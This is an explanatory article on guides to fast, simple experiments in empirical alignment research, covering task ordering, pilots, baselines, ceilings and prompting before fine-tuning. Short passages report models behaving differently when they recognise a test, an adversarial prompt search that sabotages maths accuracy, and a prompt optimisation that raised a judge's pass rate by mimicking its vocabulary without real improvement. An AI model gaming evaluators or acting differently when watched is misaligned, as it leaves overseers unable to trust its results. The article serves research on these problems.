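# Guides to quick, simple experiments in empirical alignment research

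## The guides, their authors and the terms they use

Empirical alignment research uses experiments to find out whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to test ways of making them do so. Most of these experiments now involve language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2018, several researchers have published guides to running such research projects, mainly for newcomers.

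A typical reader of these guides is deciding what to do this week. They know a handful of machine-learning papers, have recently picked up several promising ideas and want to combine them into one ambitious project. The plan might be to collect a dataset, train a model on it, build a tool for inspecting the model and then compare several versions of the tool. Any of these steps could fail, and a failure in the last would waste months of work on the others.

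The guides give broadly the same advice, which is to run the simplest experiment that could show an idea fails and to arrange to see the result within hours or days. They recommend trying a standard method first, often just a well-written prompt to an existing model, and building something elaborate only when the simple version has given a reason to. This advice is based on the authors' experience as researchers and supervisors, not on controlled comparisons between ways of working.

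### Language models and the vocabulary of the guides

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To produce an answer, the program picks one of these, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The prompt is the text that the user supplies. It can include a question, instructions, background or examples, and changing it does not change the weights.

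Training sets a model's weights. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its predictions are from the desired output (the loss), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. The first round, on an enormous collection of text, costs far more than a newcomer could spend. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round on a smaller set of examples, which adapts an existing model to a task or gives it a particular behaviour.

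Each layer of a model turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Unlike the fixed weights, they change with every prompt, and they can carry information about a passage even when that information never appears in the model's answer. Interpretability research studies a model's internals, including its activations. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations that produce it.

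Of the guides' methods described below, the first three need only a prompt and the model's answers, the next two change the model's weights, and the last three work on its activations.

- Few-shot prompting: putting worked examples of the wanted behaviour into the prompt.
- Best-of-N sampling: drawing N answers from a model and keeping the one that a scorer, often another model, rates highest.
- Reading the chain of thought: examining the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.
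- Supervised fine-tuning: further training of a model on examples of the wanted output.
- Reinforcement learning: training a model by rewarding outputs that a scorer rates highly.
- Linear probe: a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true.
- Steering vector: a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour.
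- Sparse autoencoder: a second network that splits activations into many features, in the hope that a person can interpret each one.

A few more terms concern the planning of a project.

- Baseline: a simple or standard method whose result a more complex method must beat.
- Ceiling: the best result a design could reach, which a researcher estimates by replacing a hard component with a version that cheats.
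- De-risk: to find out cheaply whether a part of a project can work before investing in it.
- Feedback loop: the path from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. It is short when that takes little time.
- Proxy task: a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real research goal.
- Time-box: a period of exploration with a length fixed in advance, at whose end the researcher decides whether to go on.
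- Method minimalism: Google DeepMind's name for using the simplest method that works and adding complexity only after simpler ones fail.

### The guides, 2018 to 2025

Much of the later advice goes back to *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), an essay that Jacob Steinhardt published on his Stanford web page before he became an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The essay is about any project with several uncertain parts, rather than about alignment, and takes its examples from machine learning and mathematics. Steinhardt argued for starting with the parts that yield the most information per unit of time. His evidence was that he had made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. He said other changes also contributed, so it is unclear from his record how much the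 method helped. He still expected it to at least double the output of a reader who was not already working in a similar way.

Two guides from about the same time cover machine learning in general. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, recommended building from simple models to complex ones, because a misconfigured network usually trains without an error message and performs a little worse. John Schulman wrote *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) for the OpenAI Fellows programme in December 2017 and posted it two years later. In it he discusses how to choose problems and organise one's time, and warns against abandoning promising ideas too soon.

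Lawrence Chan wrote *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* for a narrower audience, around New Year 2023. He was responding to conversations he had in the second half of 2022 with many newcomers to AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area, some of them from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. Most were trying to combine several ideas they had recently learned into one ambitious project, sometimes one a mentor had assigned. Chan thought this was a poor approach in machine learning, where published claims are often wrong and techniques that work may not work for the reasons people give.

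Chan used "touching reality" to mean getting concrete feedback on an idea, usually from an experiment and less often from a theory precise enough to prove new theorems with. Writing code does not count by itself. He saw two common mistakes among new researchers. One was getting too little of this feedback, which he associated with people from online alignment forums. The other was reluctance to form detailed explanations of how models behave, which he associated with academia and industry. His post addresses only the first, so a reader prone to the second could draw the wrong lesson from it. Chan gave a similar warning when he collected his advice as *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, saying that he had aimed much of it at his past self and that some readers would need the opposite.

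Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* in February 2024. It collects advice he had given to collaborators. It is limited to highly experimental work on language models and explicitly excludes interpretability. His examples of suitable topics include scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check), adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause misbehaviour) and chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the written reasoning reflects what actually led to the answer).

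Perez roughly weighted what makes a strong collaborator, giving 70 per cent to getting ideas to work quickly, 20 per cent to driving the project's direction, and the rest to clear communication and everything else. He gives execution even more weight for beginners, since he has often chosen the direction himself. The guide helps most where a mentor has already picked a worthwhile question, and Perez set the choice of project aside as important but separate. He took from Steinhardt the aim of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible and turned it into a fixed sequence of methods, from messages in a chat window to reinforcement learning. He thought most people could become good to great by his criteria with 6 to 18 months of trying, and admitted that he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months into research.

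In January 2025, John Hughes and Perez published a more practical companion, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. Hughes, the main writer, was an independent researcher who had been a MATS mentee in the summer of 2023. He and Perez wrote it for people about to start a programme such as MATS, though they thought experienced researchers might still find a new tool in it. Much of the text covers terminals, code editors and software packages, and they released two collections of shared code with it. They also separated two modes of work, one for quickly finding out whether an idea is feasible and one for building a larger project that other people can maintain. The tool recommendations have dated fastest. Hughes and Perez already considered coding assistants essential, but they reported that Devin, an agent that carries out programming tasks by itself, had got stuck on problems such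 as the wrong version of a programming language.

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and works in a field that Perez had left out. In April 2025, after supervising more than 20 papers, he began a sequence of posts titled *How I Think About My Research Process*. He divided research into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and distilling the findings into claims that others can check. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck early because they believe they should already have a hypothesis, when they are still exploring and do not yet know the right questions. The second post, *My Research Process*, covers scepticism, prioritisation and speed. Two more cover research taste and writing papers. Nanda hoped the sequence would be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops, but warned that his own experience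 shaped all of it.

In December 2025 Nanda's team published the last of these guides, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team was disappointed with progress towards that goal, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Newer models also behaved in ways worth studying directly, such as acting differently when they recognise a test. The team now starts from a concrete problem, measures progress on a proxy task and tries simple methods first.

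Google DeepMind's team wrote the text for other interpretability researchers, in companies and universities, and stated which of its own beliefs the argument depends on. The team mainly wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well, and it wants its work to bring benefits within about ten years. It thought either of these was enough to motivate some of its high-level approach. The team conceded that parts of the framework matter less for researchers who seek scientific understanding for its own sake, but maintained that they should still test their insights on objective tasks.

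### How the advice spread and what has changed since

These guides share some contributors and sources, which partly explains why they agree. Perez and Nanda each contributed to two of them, and Chan, Perez and Nanda all refer readers to Steinhardt's essay. A link post on the Effective Altruism Forum also recommended the essay's framework for uncertain projects outside machine learning.

MAIA, the AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also teaches this advice. Part of the final week of its course covers the empirical research workflow. Students are meant to learn to prioritise experiments by how much information they provide and to design fast experimental loops. The recommended readings include Steinhardt's essay and Schulman's guide, along with Nanda's post on writing papers and a different piece by Perez.

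When Chan reviewed his post in December 2024, two years after writing it, he thought its message had largely got through. He stood by its central idea and practical suggestions but would no longer actively recommend it. ChatGPT had been a month old when he wrote it, and many projects that were purely conceptual in 2022 had since become possible to test. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities had become a major area of safety work, in which an experiment can be as simple as pasting a prompt into a chat window. Anthropic had become a central employer, and junior applicants knew that it valued quick results. Other people, including Perez and Nanda, had written down the same advice. Chan would have added only that early experiments also help because even small concrete results keep most researchers motivated. His account of the field is one insider's impression, though it fits with the other guides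 that appeared around the same time.

Chan returned to the subject in April 2026 with three short posts on the feedback he gives most often to junior collaborators. In 2022 he had worried that people ran no experiments, but these posts are for people who run many and may misread them. According to *My most common advice for junior researchers*, he most often tells them to do quick sanity checks, such as looking at typical examples in the data or confirming that a model's reasoning was switched on. He had been involved in research where it was off by accident. Another post advises saying precisely what one means, and *Common advice #3* recommends asking "why" one more time. Each post also describes what taking its advice too far looks like.

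AI agents that write and run code have contributed to the same trend. One reader of Perez's tips asked whether they still hold when anyone with an agent can quickly try a series of experiments, and suggested that the hard part had become keeping direction and recognising useful findings. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, offers lessons on using agents to write software and run experiments. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026), by a researcher who works mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, describes the new routine more fully. The researcher describes an experiment, leaves an agent to run it from start to finish on a rented machine, and comes back to a written report. On a good day, several of these loops run in parallel. Reviewing the agent's work now takes up more of the researcher's time than anything else, and a human still chooses what the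 agent should test.

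## Choosing which uncertainty to test first

Many projects fail if any one of their parts fails, so work on the easy parts can be wasted if a hard part doesn't work out. Steinhardt used to start with the easy parts, which serve as a warm-up and give a feeling of progress. He would then reach the hard part and meet an obstacle that forced him to rethink the whole plan. For example, he might spend a while making sure that an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, then realise that it was not flexible enough for realistic uses. He could keep little of the earlier work, because he could not just replace the hard part with a different one and leave the rest unchanged.

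Starting with the hardest part avoids this problem but creates another, because "hard" can mean either likely to fail or slow. Steinhardt imagined a tricky but familiar calculation that takes a few days and a much shorter, unfamiliar task. The short task should come first, because if it fails after the calculation is finished, those days are wasted. He thought this order would usually be right even if the calculation were more likely to fail. A task should therefore come earlier if it is more likely to fail or quicker to do. Steinhardt's rule of starting with the task that gives the most information per unit of time accounts for both factors.

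### Two ways to measure information

Steinhardt proposed two ways to apply this rule. Both require estimating the chance p that a task succeeds and the time T it takes.

One way to choose which task to do first is to work out how much time an early failure would save, since a failure makes the remaining tasks unnecessary. Steinhardt compared an easy task that takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success with a hard task that takes 4 hours and has a 40 per cent chance. Doing the easy task first gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 4 hours, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard task first gives a 60 per cent chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should come first. The order reverses if the hard task takes only 2 hours, or if the easy one has a 95 per cent chance of success.

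The second way is to compare failure rates per minute of work. Steinhardt assumed that a failure is equally likely in any minute, no matter how long the researcher has already worked on the task. If a task takes T minutes and has probability p of finishing without a failure, then p = e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate, so λ = −ln(p)/T. The rate is 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so by this measure the hard task should come first.

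The two calculations give opposite answers because they are based on different assumptions about when a failure becomes apparent. In the first, it becomes apparent only at the end, so a failed attempt at the hard task always takes 4 hours. In the second, it often becomes apparent earlier, which reduces the expected time spent on the hard task from 240 minutes to about 157. The expected time for the easy task hardly changes, falling from 30 minutes to 28.

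The order of the tasks makes little difference in this example. If failures show only at the end, the project takes 246 minutes on average with the easy task first and 252 with the hard task first. If failures can show at any time, it takes about 170 and 169 minutes. The two methods agree when one task is both much quicker and much riskier. Steinhardt's other example has a 12-hour task with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 2-hour task with a 65 per cent chance. Doing the short task first saves 4.2 hours on average, against 0.2 hours for the other order, and the short task's failure rate per hour is about 25 times as high.

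### The exact rule for independent steps

Steinhardt thought that the first method becomes impractical with more than two tasks because it requires comparing every possible order, and ten tasks have more than 3.6 million. This comparison is unnecessary if the tasks are independent, can be done in any order, and each show a failure only once finished. In that case, one can divide each task's chance of failure by its time, (1 − p)/T, and start with the task that has the highest result.

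To see why, take any order and swap two neighbouring steps. The time spent on earlier steps stays the same. So does the chance of reaching the later ones, since both neighbours have to succeed either way. Only the time spent on the pair can change. If the project gets that far, doing step 1 before step 2 takes T₁ + p₁T₂ on average, and the opposite order takes T₂ + p₂T₁. Step 1 should come first if

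T₁ + p₁T₂ < T₂ + p₂T₁,

which is the same as

(1 − p₁)/T₁ > (1 − p₂)/T₂.

Any order not sorted by this ratio has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair reduces the expected time. Repeating these swaps leads to the sorted order, so no other order can be faster.

Steinhardt's two methods apply the same rule with different assumptions about when failures appear. The same proof covers the second method if T becomes the time a researcher expects to spend on the step, allowing for early failures. With a constant failure rate, the chance of failure divided by that expected time is exactly λ.

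Suppose three steps take 2, 8 and 16 hours and have a 70, 60 and 90 per cent chance of success, respectively. In the best order, the 2-hour step comes first and always runs, the 8-hour step is needed 70 per cent of the time, and the 16-hour step is needed 42 per cent of the time. The expected total is 2 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.42 × 16 = 14.3 hours.

| Order of the steps | Reason for choosing it | Expected hours |
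|---|---|---|
| 2 h, 8 h, 16 h | Highest (1 − p)/T first | 14.3 |
| 8 h, 2 h, 16 h | Most likely to fail first | 15.9 |
| 16 h, 2 h, 8 h | Least likely to fail first | 22.8 |
| 16 h, 8 h, 2 h | Reverse of the best order | 24.3 |

The project has a 38 per cent chance of success in every order, and a successful project always takes 26 hours. Good orders save time only by reducing the hours spent on projects that fail. In this example the quickest-first order is also the best, but that isn't always so.

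Operations researchers studied this problem before Steinhardt wrote his essay. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar (2004) treated it as a scheduling problem in factory inspection, where an item must pass several tests and inspection stops at the first failure. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) uses the swap argument for the related task of finding the one faulty part in a broken system as cheaply as possible.

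The rule is less reliable when its assumptions fail. In the review *Sequential testing problem*, Ünlüyurt (2025) found that such problems become much harder if the outcomes depend on each other or if some steps have to wait for others. Both versions are NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This matters less for a small research project, because five steps have at most 120 orders and a short program can compare them all.

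A bigger difficulty is that the estimates are rough. Steinhardt said his numbers were made up and that in practice he only sorts tasks into a few broad levels of likely success. He estimates time better, with an average error of about 30 per cent, though he is sometimes much further off. He thought others could get better at estimating time within a few weeks by writing down an estimate for each task, recording how long it took, and breaking the work into pieces of 20 minutes to 2 hours. Rough estimates are good enough for choosing between a risky task that takes an afternoon and a safe one that takes two weeks, but not for settling a close case such as his 30-minute and 4-hour tasks.

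### Finding out before finishing a step

Steinhardt guessed that sorting tasks by failure rate would make a researcher two or three times as efficient, but he expected de-risking to help much more. His basic pattern is to de-risk all the parts as far as possible before carrying any of them out.

In the three-step example, suppose a one-hour pilot would catch three-quarters of the failures in the 8-hour step. The pilot then has a 30 per cent chance of ending the project within an hour, a higher ratio than any of the full steps, so it should come first. The expected total falls from 14.3 to 13.0 hours, even though the pilot adds an hour to every project that succeeds. This assumes that the pilot never rejects a step that would have worked. If it sometimes does, researchers have to weigh the time saved against the risk of dropping a good idea.

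A small data sample is often the simplest pilot. Steinhardt described a project that requires training a model on a large dataset. Preparing the dataset means finding disk space, converting files and adding information from other sources. He suggested first downloading a few thousand examples, reading several by hand and calculating some summary statistics. If the data are unsuitable, the researcher can look for another dataset, or learn after a few attempts that no suitable one exists, before training anything.

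It also helps to use stand-ins for parts that are not in doubt. *Velocity in Research*, Liu and Gillespie's slides for a Stanford course on how to do computer science research, gives the example of a team extending AudioCLIP, a model that links sound, images and text, so that it can use video. The team planned to download videos, take two frames from each, change the model to accept both frames and train it again. Two weeks later, it was still downloading. Liu and Gillespie recommend changing the model first and feeding it two fake frames made of zeros, then using frames from one real video, and only then collecting the rest. The fake frames can show whether the modified model runs, but not whether video improves it, which was the team's research question. If that is the main doubt, the team should get to a small amount of real video quickly.

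Miranda (2026) describes a case in which the shortcuts didn't change the main question. Larger language models had appeared to gain some abilities suddenly, and Miranda and two colleagues suspected that this came from the way researchers scored the answers. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets a whole five-digit answer right only 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, that rises to 59 per cent, so a steady improvement can look like a jump. To test this, they changed one line of code so that the score gave credit for partly correct answers. They produced a plot within a week by using arithmetic problems, which a program can generate, instead of questions in Persian, and by paying for access to GPT-3.5 instead of training a model.

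#### Ceilings, baselines and brute force

Steinhardt suggested estimating the ceiling on a design's performance by building a prototype that cheats on the hard component, for example by looking up the correct answers in the test data. If the prototype still performs badly, a real version of the component is unlikely to make the design work. If it performs well, the component may be worth building. But if the hard component is the main source of doubt, it is better to cheat on everything else and build that component first.

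Chan gave an example from research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can reach a better answer. A researcher with new debating rules could try them with people in place of the models. Chan thought this would probably give a weak upper bound on how well the technique could work. The bound is weak because people and models may be good at different things.

Alignment researchers also use ceilings to measure how much a method has achieved. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supplies the labels, or supposed correct answers, for training a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers measure the weak model, the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and a strong model trained on correct labels.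 The last of these is the ceiling, and it cheats because in the situation of interest nobody would have the correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

(weak-to-strong result − weak result) / (ceiling − weak result).

If the three results were 60, 72 and 80 per cent, the method would have recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60 per cent of the gap.

A ceiling measured this way is an estimate, so a method can exceed it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the procedure to reward models, which score the answers of other models. A method named ANCHOR beat its ceiling by 0.11 points on average when the training and test data came from the same domain. In new domains, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels from those domains. Only 0.23 of these points came from using weak labels, and the rest from the change of domain. This breakdown is more useful than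 the total for someone trying to improve ANCHOR, because better handling of weak labels could have closed very little of the gap.

Baselines mark the lower end of the range, and Steinhardt recommended them because complicated methods often do worse than the baselines. If a baseline is close to the ceiling, the complicated method also has little left to gain.

He recommended brute force for similar reasons. If a slow solution is easy to write and a fast one is difficult, a researcher can use the slow one to check whether the rest of the project works, and later use its output to find mistakes in the fast version. This is less useful if the slow version delays every experiment, or if the project needs a fast version and nobody knows whether one is possible.

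In theoretical work, a counterexample can serve the same purpose as a pilot. If a proof relies on an intermediate claim, one counterexample to that claim rules out the whole technique. Steinhardt also advised running a simulation to check that a statement appears true before trying to prove it.

### Two projects that an early test might have saved

Chan illustrated his advice with two of his own failures. In late 2016 and early 2017 he spent a month on tree-structured neural networks, which combine words according to a sentence's grammatical structure instead of reading them one by one, as most language networks did at the time. He thought they were clearly right for language and had no other machine-learning ideas. He spent most of the month on the details of an early version of TensorFlow, a software library, and ran few experiments. He later thought he would have noticed the problem much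 sooner if he had made up small tasks on which trees should help and trained small models on them.

That particular test might have misled him, because a toy task designed around an idea's strength can make the idea look better than it is. Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015) had already tried something similar in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, using an invented language of nested logical statements in which a network had to follow the structure to understand a sentence. With the largest training set, the tree networks reached between 98.4 and 98.9 per cent accuracy, and a standard word-by-word network reached 94.8 per cent. But they noted that direct comparisons on ordinary language had found only modest gains from trees, or none.

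A baseline on real tasks would have been more informative, and one was already available. In *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, Li, Luong and colleagues (2015) compared the two kinds of network on four types of language task. Trees helped mainly when a network had to connect distant words. Even then, word-by-word networks could get similar results if they processed long sentences in pieces, split at the punctuation. Chan could have read this paper in an afternoon, and doing so could have saved much of the month.

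Chan's second project took several months at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He wanted to build a system that learns what people want by choosing which questions to ask them. Choosing good questions requires an estimate of the system's uncertainty, so Chan planned to use Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. Calculating those ranges exactly takes too much computation, so researchers use approximations. Chan trusted these because well-known professors had published impressive results. He struggled to get the networks working on his tasks, and nothing came of the project. A few months later, a research engineer at the centre found that many of the approximation algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often could not approximate simple four-dimensional distributions.

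Nobody seems to have written up the engineer's result, but published work supports the general point. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek tested many approximations in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018), using problems where a system makes a series of choices and learns from the rewards. Many approximations that had worked well for ordinary prediction did poorly. A simpler method, which applied exact Bayesian regression only to the last layer of a network, was robust and easy to tune.

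The toy test suited this second project better because Chan needed the approximation to work as one part of a larger system. If it failed on a simple distribution, he would have little reason to rely on it for a harder one, though passing would not have shown that the whole system would work. Tree networks, by contrast, were likely to pass the toy test, and Chan needed to know whether they helped with real language. He later added to his post a reader's warning that good results on toy examples are not enough. The reader thought improvements in deep learning often disappear on realistic tasks, and recommended simple experiments that use a real model.

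### What one failure shows

One objection to all of these tests is that a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a general idea. A bug, a poor choice of settings or an unlucky dataset can make a sound idea fail. Steinhardt agreed, and wrote that someone who concludes "I tried X and it didn't work" may have tested only 0.1 per cent of the ways to implement X. If an approach has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 combinations. Testing the steps separately would take only 30 attempts, but he found that steps usually affect one another, so several parts of an experiment may have to be right at once before it gives any useful signal.

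A failure should change a researcher's mind more if a sound idea would usually succeed at the first attempt. Suppose an idea has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If one in ten implementations of a sound idea works, a single failure lowers that chance only to 47 per cent, and after ten independent failures it is still 26 per cent. But if eight in ten work, one failure lowers it to 17 per cent. A quick test is therefore best at ruling out ideas that ought to work easily.

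Steinhardt answered the objection by asking why an attempt failed. The reason may rule out a whole group of approaches at once, or it may suggest a way round the problem. He once spent months on different approaches before realising that they all failed for the same reason, even though he had the evidence after a couple of weeks. Now he tries early on to show that an idea cannot work. He rules it out only if he finds a solid argument against it, not because he has lost motivation after a few attempts. If he feels pessimistic but cannot find such an argument, he often becomes more optimistic.

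Later research on Chan's two topics shows how this can work. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) replaced the grammatical trees in language networks with trivial ones, such as a tree that always splits a sentence in half. The trivial trees did about as well or better on all ten tasks. Grammar was therefore probably not the main reason tree networks succeeded, which undermines the intuition that had drawn Chan to them. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that two common approximations have a basic limitation in networks with a single hidden layer. Their experiments suggested that exact calculation does not have the same problem, so the limitation came from the approximations rather than the Bayesian model. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where they showed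 that good approximations exist but found that the usual training can still miss them.

### Trying many approaches quickly

Explanations are not always this clear. Michael Bernstein, who created the Stanford lecture that Liu and Gillespie adapted, puts more weight on trying many approaches. He divides the work into two skills, vectoring and velocity. Vectoring means choosing the project's biggest current risk. In *Vectoring in Research*, he tells students to list their open questions, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and pick one they can answer in about a week. One of his projects began with the hunch that ordinary people, not just a few antisocial ones, are responsible for much of the abuse in online comments. Asking whether this is true of one news site is still too broad. A possible first question is whether people write such comments when they are angry.

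When each test is limited to a week, testing the biggest risk first differs little from Steinhardt's method, even though he rejected doing the hardest part first. If every question takes about the same time, (1 − p)/T is highest for the question most likely to make the project fail.

Velocity is how fast a researcher reduces the chosen risk. In *Velocity in Research*, Bernstein separates the core of a question, which the researcher needs in order to answer it, from the periphery, which they can fake or leave out. One of his teams wanted to use an algorithm to learn how groups of people work best, for instance with or without a leader. The team did not know whether the algorithm would learn fast enough to be useful, so before connecting it to real groups, they simulated groups with roughly realistic numbers and found that it probably would.

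Bernstein prefers velocity to progress as a measure because nearly every project has what he calls a swamp, a long period in which nothing seems to work. A student who tries many ideas in a week and sees them all fail has made little progress, but has high velocity and has probably learned a lot. He recommends exploring several approaches in parallel so that nobody becomes too attached to one.

When any one of several approaches would be enough, the ordering rule changes. According to Ünlüyurt, it is then best to rank independent attempts by their chance of success per unit of time, p/T, instead of (1 − p)/T, and start with the highest. A two-hour attempt with a 10 per cent chance should come before a 20-hour attempt with a 50 per cent chance. This rule assumes the attempts are independent, and Steinhardt lost months when his were not. Someone who tries ten approaches with the same hidden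 flaw learns little more than someone who tries one. It is therefore worth stopping after a few failures to look for a common cause, even when working quickly.

In a comment on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Sam Toyer, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that Bernstein's approach is easier to apply to empirical alignment research than Steinhardt's. Toyer thought that abstract ideas about deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to disprove, and that the failure of one teaches little about others. Since the aim is to find one insight that holds widely, this favours trying many distinct approaches. The argument is convincing where experiments take little effort and explanations are scarce, but less so for a component such as Chan's Bayesian network, where one direct test could have exposed the problem.

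Someone replying to Toyer added that researchers working on language models should rarely be in a swamp, because the field moves so fast that easier problems are usually available. Bernstein gives nearly the opposite advice. He warns that people often abandon a project after a week in the swamp because they believe they have found a fatal flaw, and says the next project will have a swamp too.

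## Trying an idea by prompting before training a model

With language models, the first test of an idea can be as short as one message. Perez thought that looking for the quickest way to de-risk each idea could give a researcher at least ten times as much information per hour as going straight to a large training run. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he lists the order in which he tries to get a model to do something new:

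1. Send 10 to 100 messages in a chat window.
2. Add 1 to 10 handwritten examples to the prompt.
3. Add many labelled examples from a dataset.
4. Use best-of-N sampling.
5. Use supervised fine-tuning.
6. Use reinforcement learning.

Perez would skip a step only for a very strong reason. He had used this order to prototype projects such as using models to write evaluations, or having one model search for inputs that make another misbehave. For other work, such as interpretability, he offered it only as an example of how to prioritise experiments.

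Any one of these methods may be enough, so by the p/T rule a quick prompt should usually come before a much slower fine-tuning run, even if fine-tuning is more likely to work. The early steps also produce material for the later ones. Errors in the first replies show what the instructions should cover, good replies can become training examples, and the scorer for best-of-N sampling can supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

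Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often models agree with users who are wrong. Each test item would contain a user's mistaken belief, a question that depends on it, and two answers, one correct and one that agrees with the user. The researcher needs 500 of these items and wonders whether a model can write them.

### Messages in a chat window

The first step is to ask several models for such questions, without giving examples, and to read the replies. Perez advises describing the wanted behaviour explicitly, explaining what the output is for, and adding an instruction against each common mistake. Some of the first 20 questions might be about matters of taste. In others, the correct answer might always be the longer one, so a model could pick it by length alone. The researcher would then ask for beliefs that can be checked in an encyclopaedia and for answers of equal length, and read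 another 20 questions.

This takes an hour or two and costs very little. If most of the questions are usable, the researcher may never need to train a model. But a few dozen replies give only a rough idea of how often the model succeeds, and a question that reads well may still fail to measure agreement with the user.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the wording of the prompt may have caused it. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The prompt they found contained irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, and reduced accuracy from 76 to 10 per cent. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Someone who looked only at the score might have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics, but reading a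 few replies would have revealed the problem.

GEPA is a program that automates this step. It runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks, shows a model the resulting reasoning, errors and scores, asks for a revised prompt, and keeps the revision if it does better. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) leaves the whole search to an AI agent. The agent ran checks that needed few resources before more demanding ones, and went back to earlier prompts when a series of changes failed.

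Revising a prompt automatically requires a score, and the new prompt may exploit flaws in the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that looks for defects and explains its findings to a judge model. One revision of the system's prompt raised the judge's pass rate for the explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A researcher who automates the search should therefore hold out some test cases and keep reading the output.

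There is little reason to skip testing an idea in a chat window first, unless the question cannot be answered by prompting, for example when the project is about what training does to a model.

### Examples in the prompt

If instructions are not enough, the next step is to give the model examples of good output. Five handwritten evaluation questions would show it what format to use and how subtle the user's mistake should be. Writing them takes perhaps an hour and is also a useful check on the idea, because a researcher who cannot write five good questions has probably not yet decided what to measure.

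Perez then looks for a source of labelled data and puts as many examples as possible into the prompt, sometimes up to the model's limit. This costs more because every request includes the examples. For instance, 200 examples of 150 tokens (words or word fragments) each add 15 million input tokens over 500 requests.

If adding examples to the prompt improves the output, the model could already do the task, but the instructions had not conveyed it. If the output doesn't improve, the examples may be unrepresentative, or the model may be copying their surface features and repeating the same few topics. Neither problem means that fine-tuning would fail.

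Examples can also make the results worse. Agrawal and colleagues tested two versions of MIPROv2, an older program for improving prompts, on six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. One version changed only the instructions, and the other also added examples. Adding examples raised the average score from 57.1 to 58.7, but only because of HotpotQA, a task that requires combining facts from several documents. The HotpotQA score rose from 38 to 58, while the average over the other five tasks fell. GEPA, which wrote only instructions, averaged 65.2 with prompts up to nine times shorter. It therefore makes sense to compare the prompt with and without examples before adding more.

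A researcher might also put earlier attempts and their scores into the prompt, hoping that the model will learn from the scores as it would in reinforcement learning. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on four benchmarks. Reversing, randomising or removing the scores hardly changed how much the models improved. The models seem to have used the attempts mainly as ordinary examples, so this method is a poor way to predict what reinforcement learning would do.

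Both steps with examples are unnecessary if the instructions already work. The larger step is also impractical if no labelled data exist or if a single example fills many pages.

### Best-of-N sampling as a preview of reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling needs a scorer but no training. Perez starts with a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's next-word probabilities unchanged. If the answers are too poor, he lowers it to about 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely. He considers 8 samples all right and 100 great. The compute needed to generate and score answers grows in proportion to N.

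Suppose 5 per cent of the evaluation questions a model writes are good. The chance that a batch of N contains at least one good question is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 34 per cent for a batch of 8 and over 99 per cent for a batch of 100. This assumes that every question has the same chance of being good. If the model always writes good questions on one topic in twenty and never on the rest, generating more questions will not help with the rest.

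The researcher also needs a scorer that can pick out the good question, because wrongly approving bad ones can remove most of the benefit of a larger batch. If the scorer approves all good questions but also 10 per cent of bad ones, it would approve about 5 good questions and 9.5 bad ones out of 100. A researcher who picks one of the approved questions at random would then have a 25 per cent chance of getting a good one with a batch of 8, and only a 34 per cent chance with a batch of 100.

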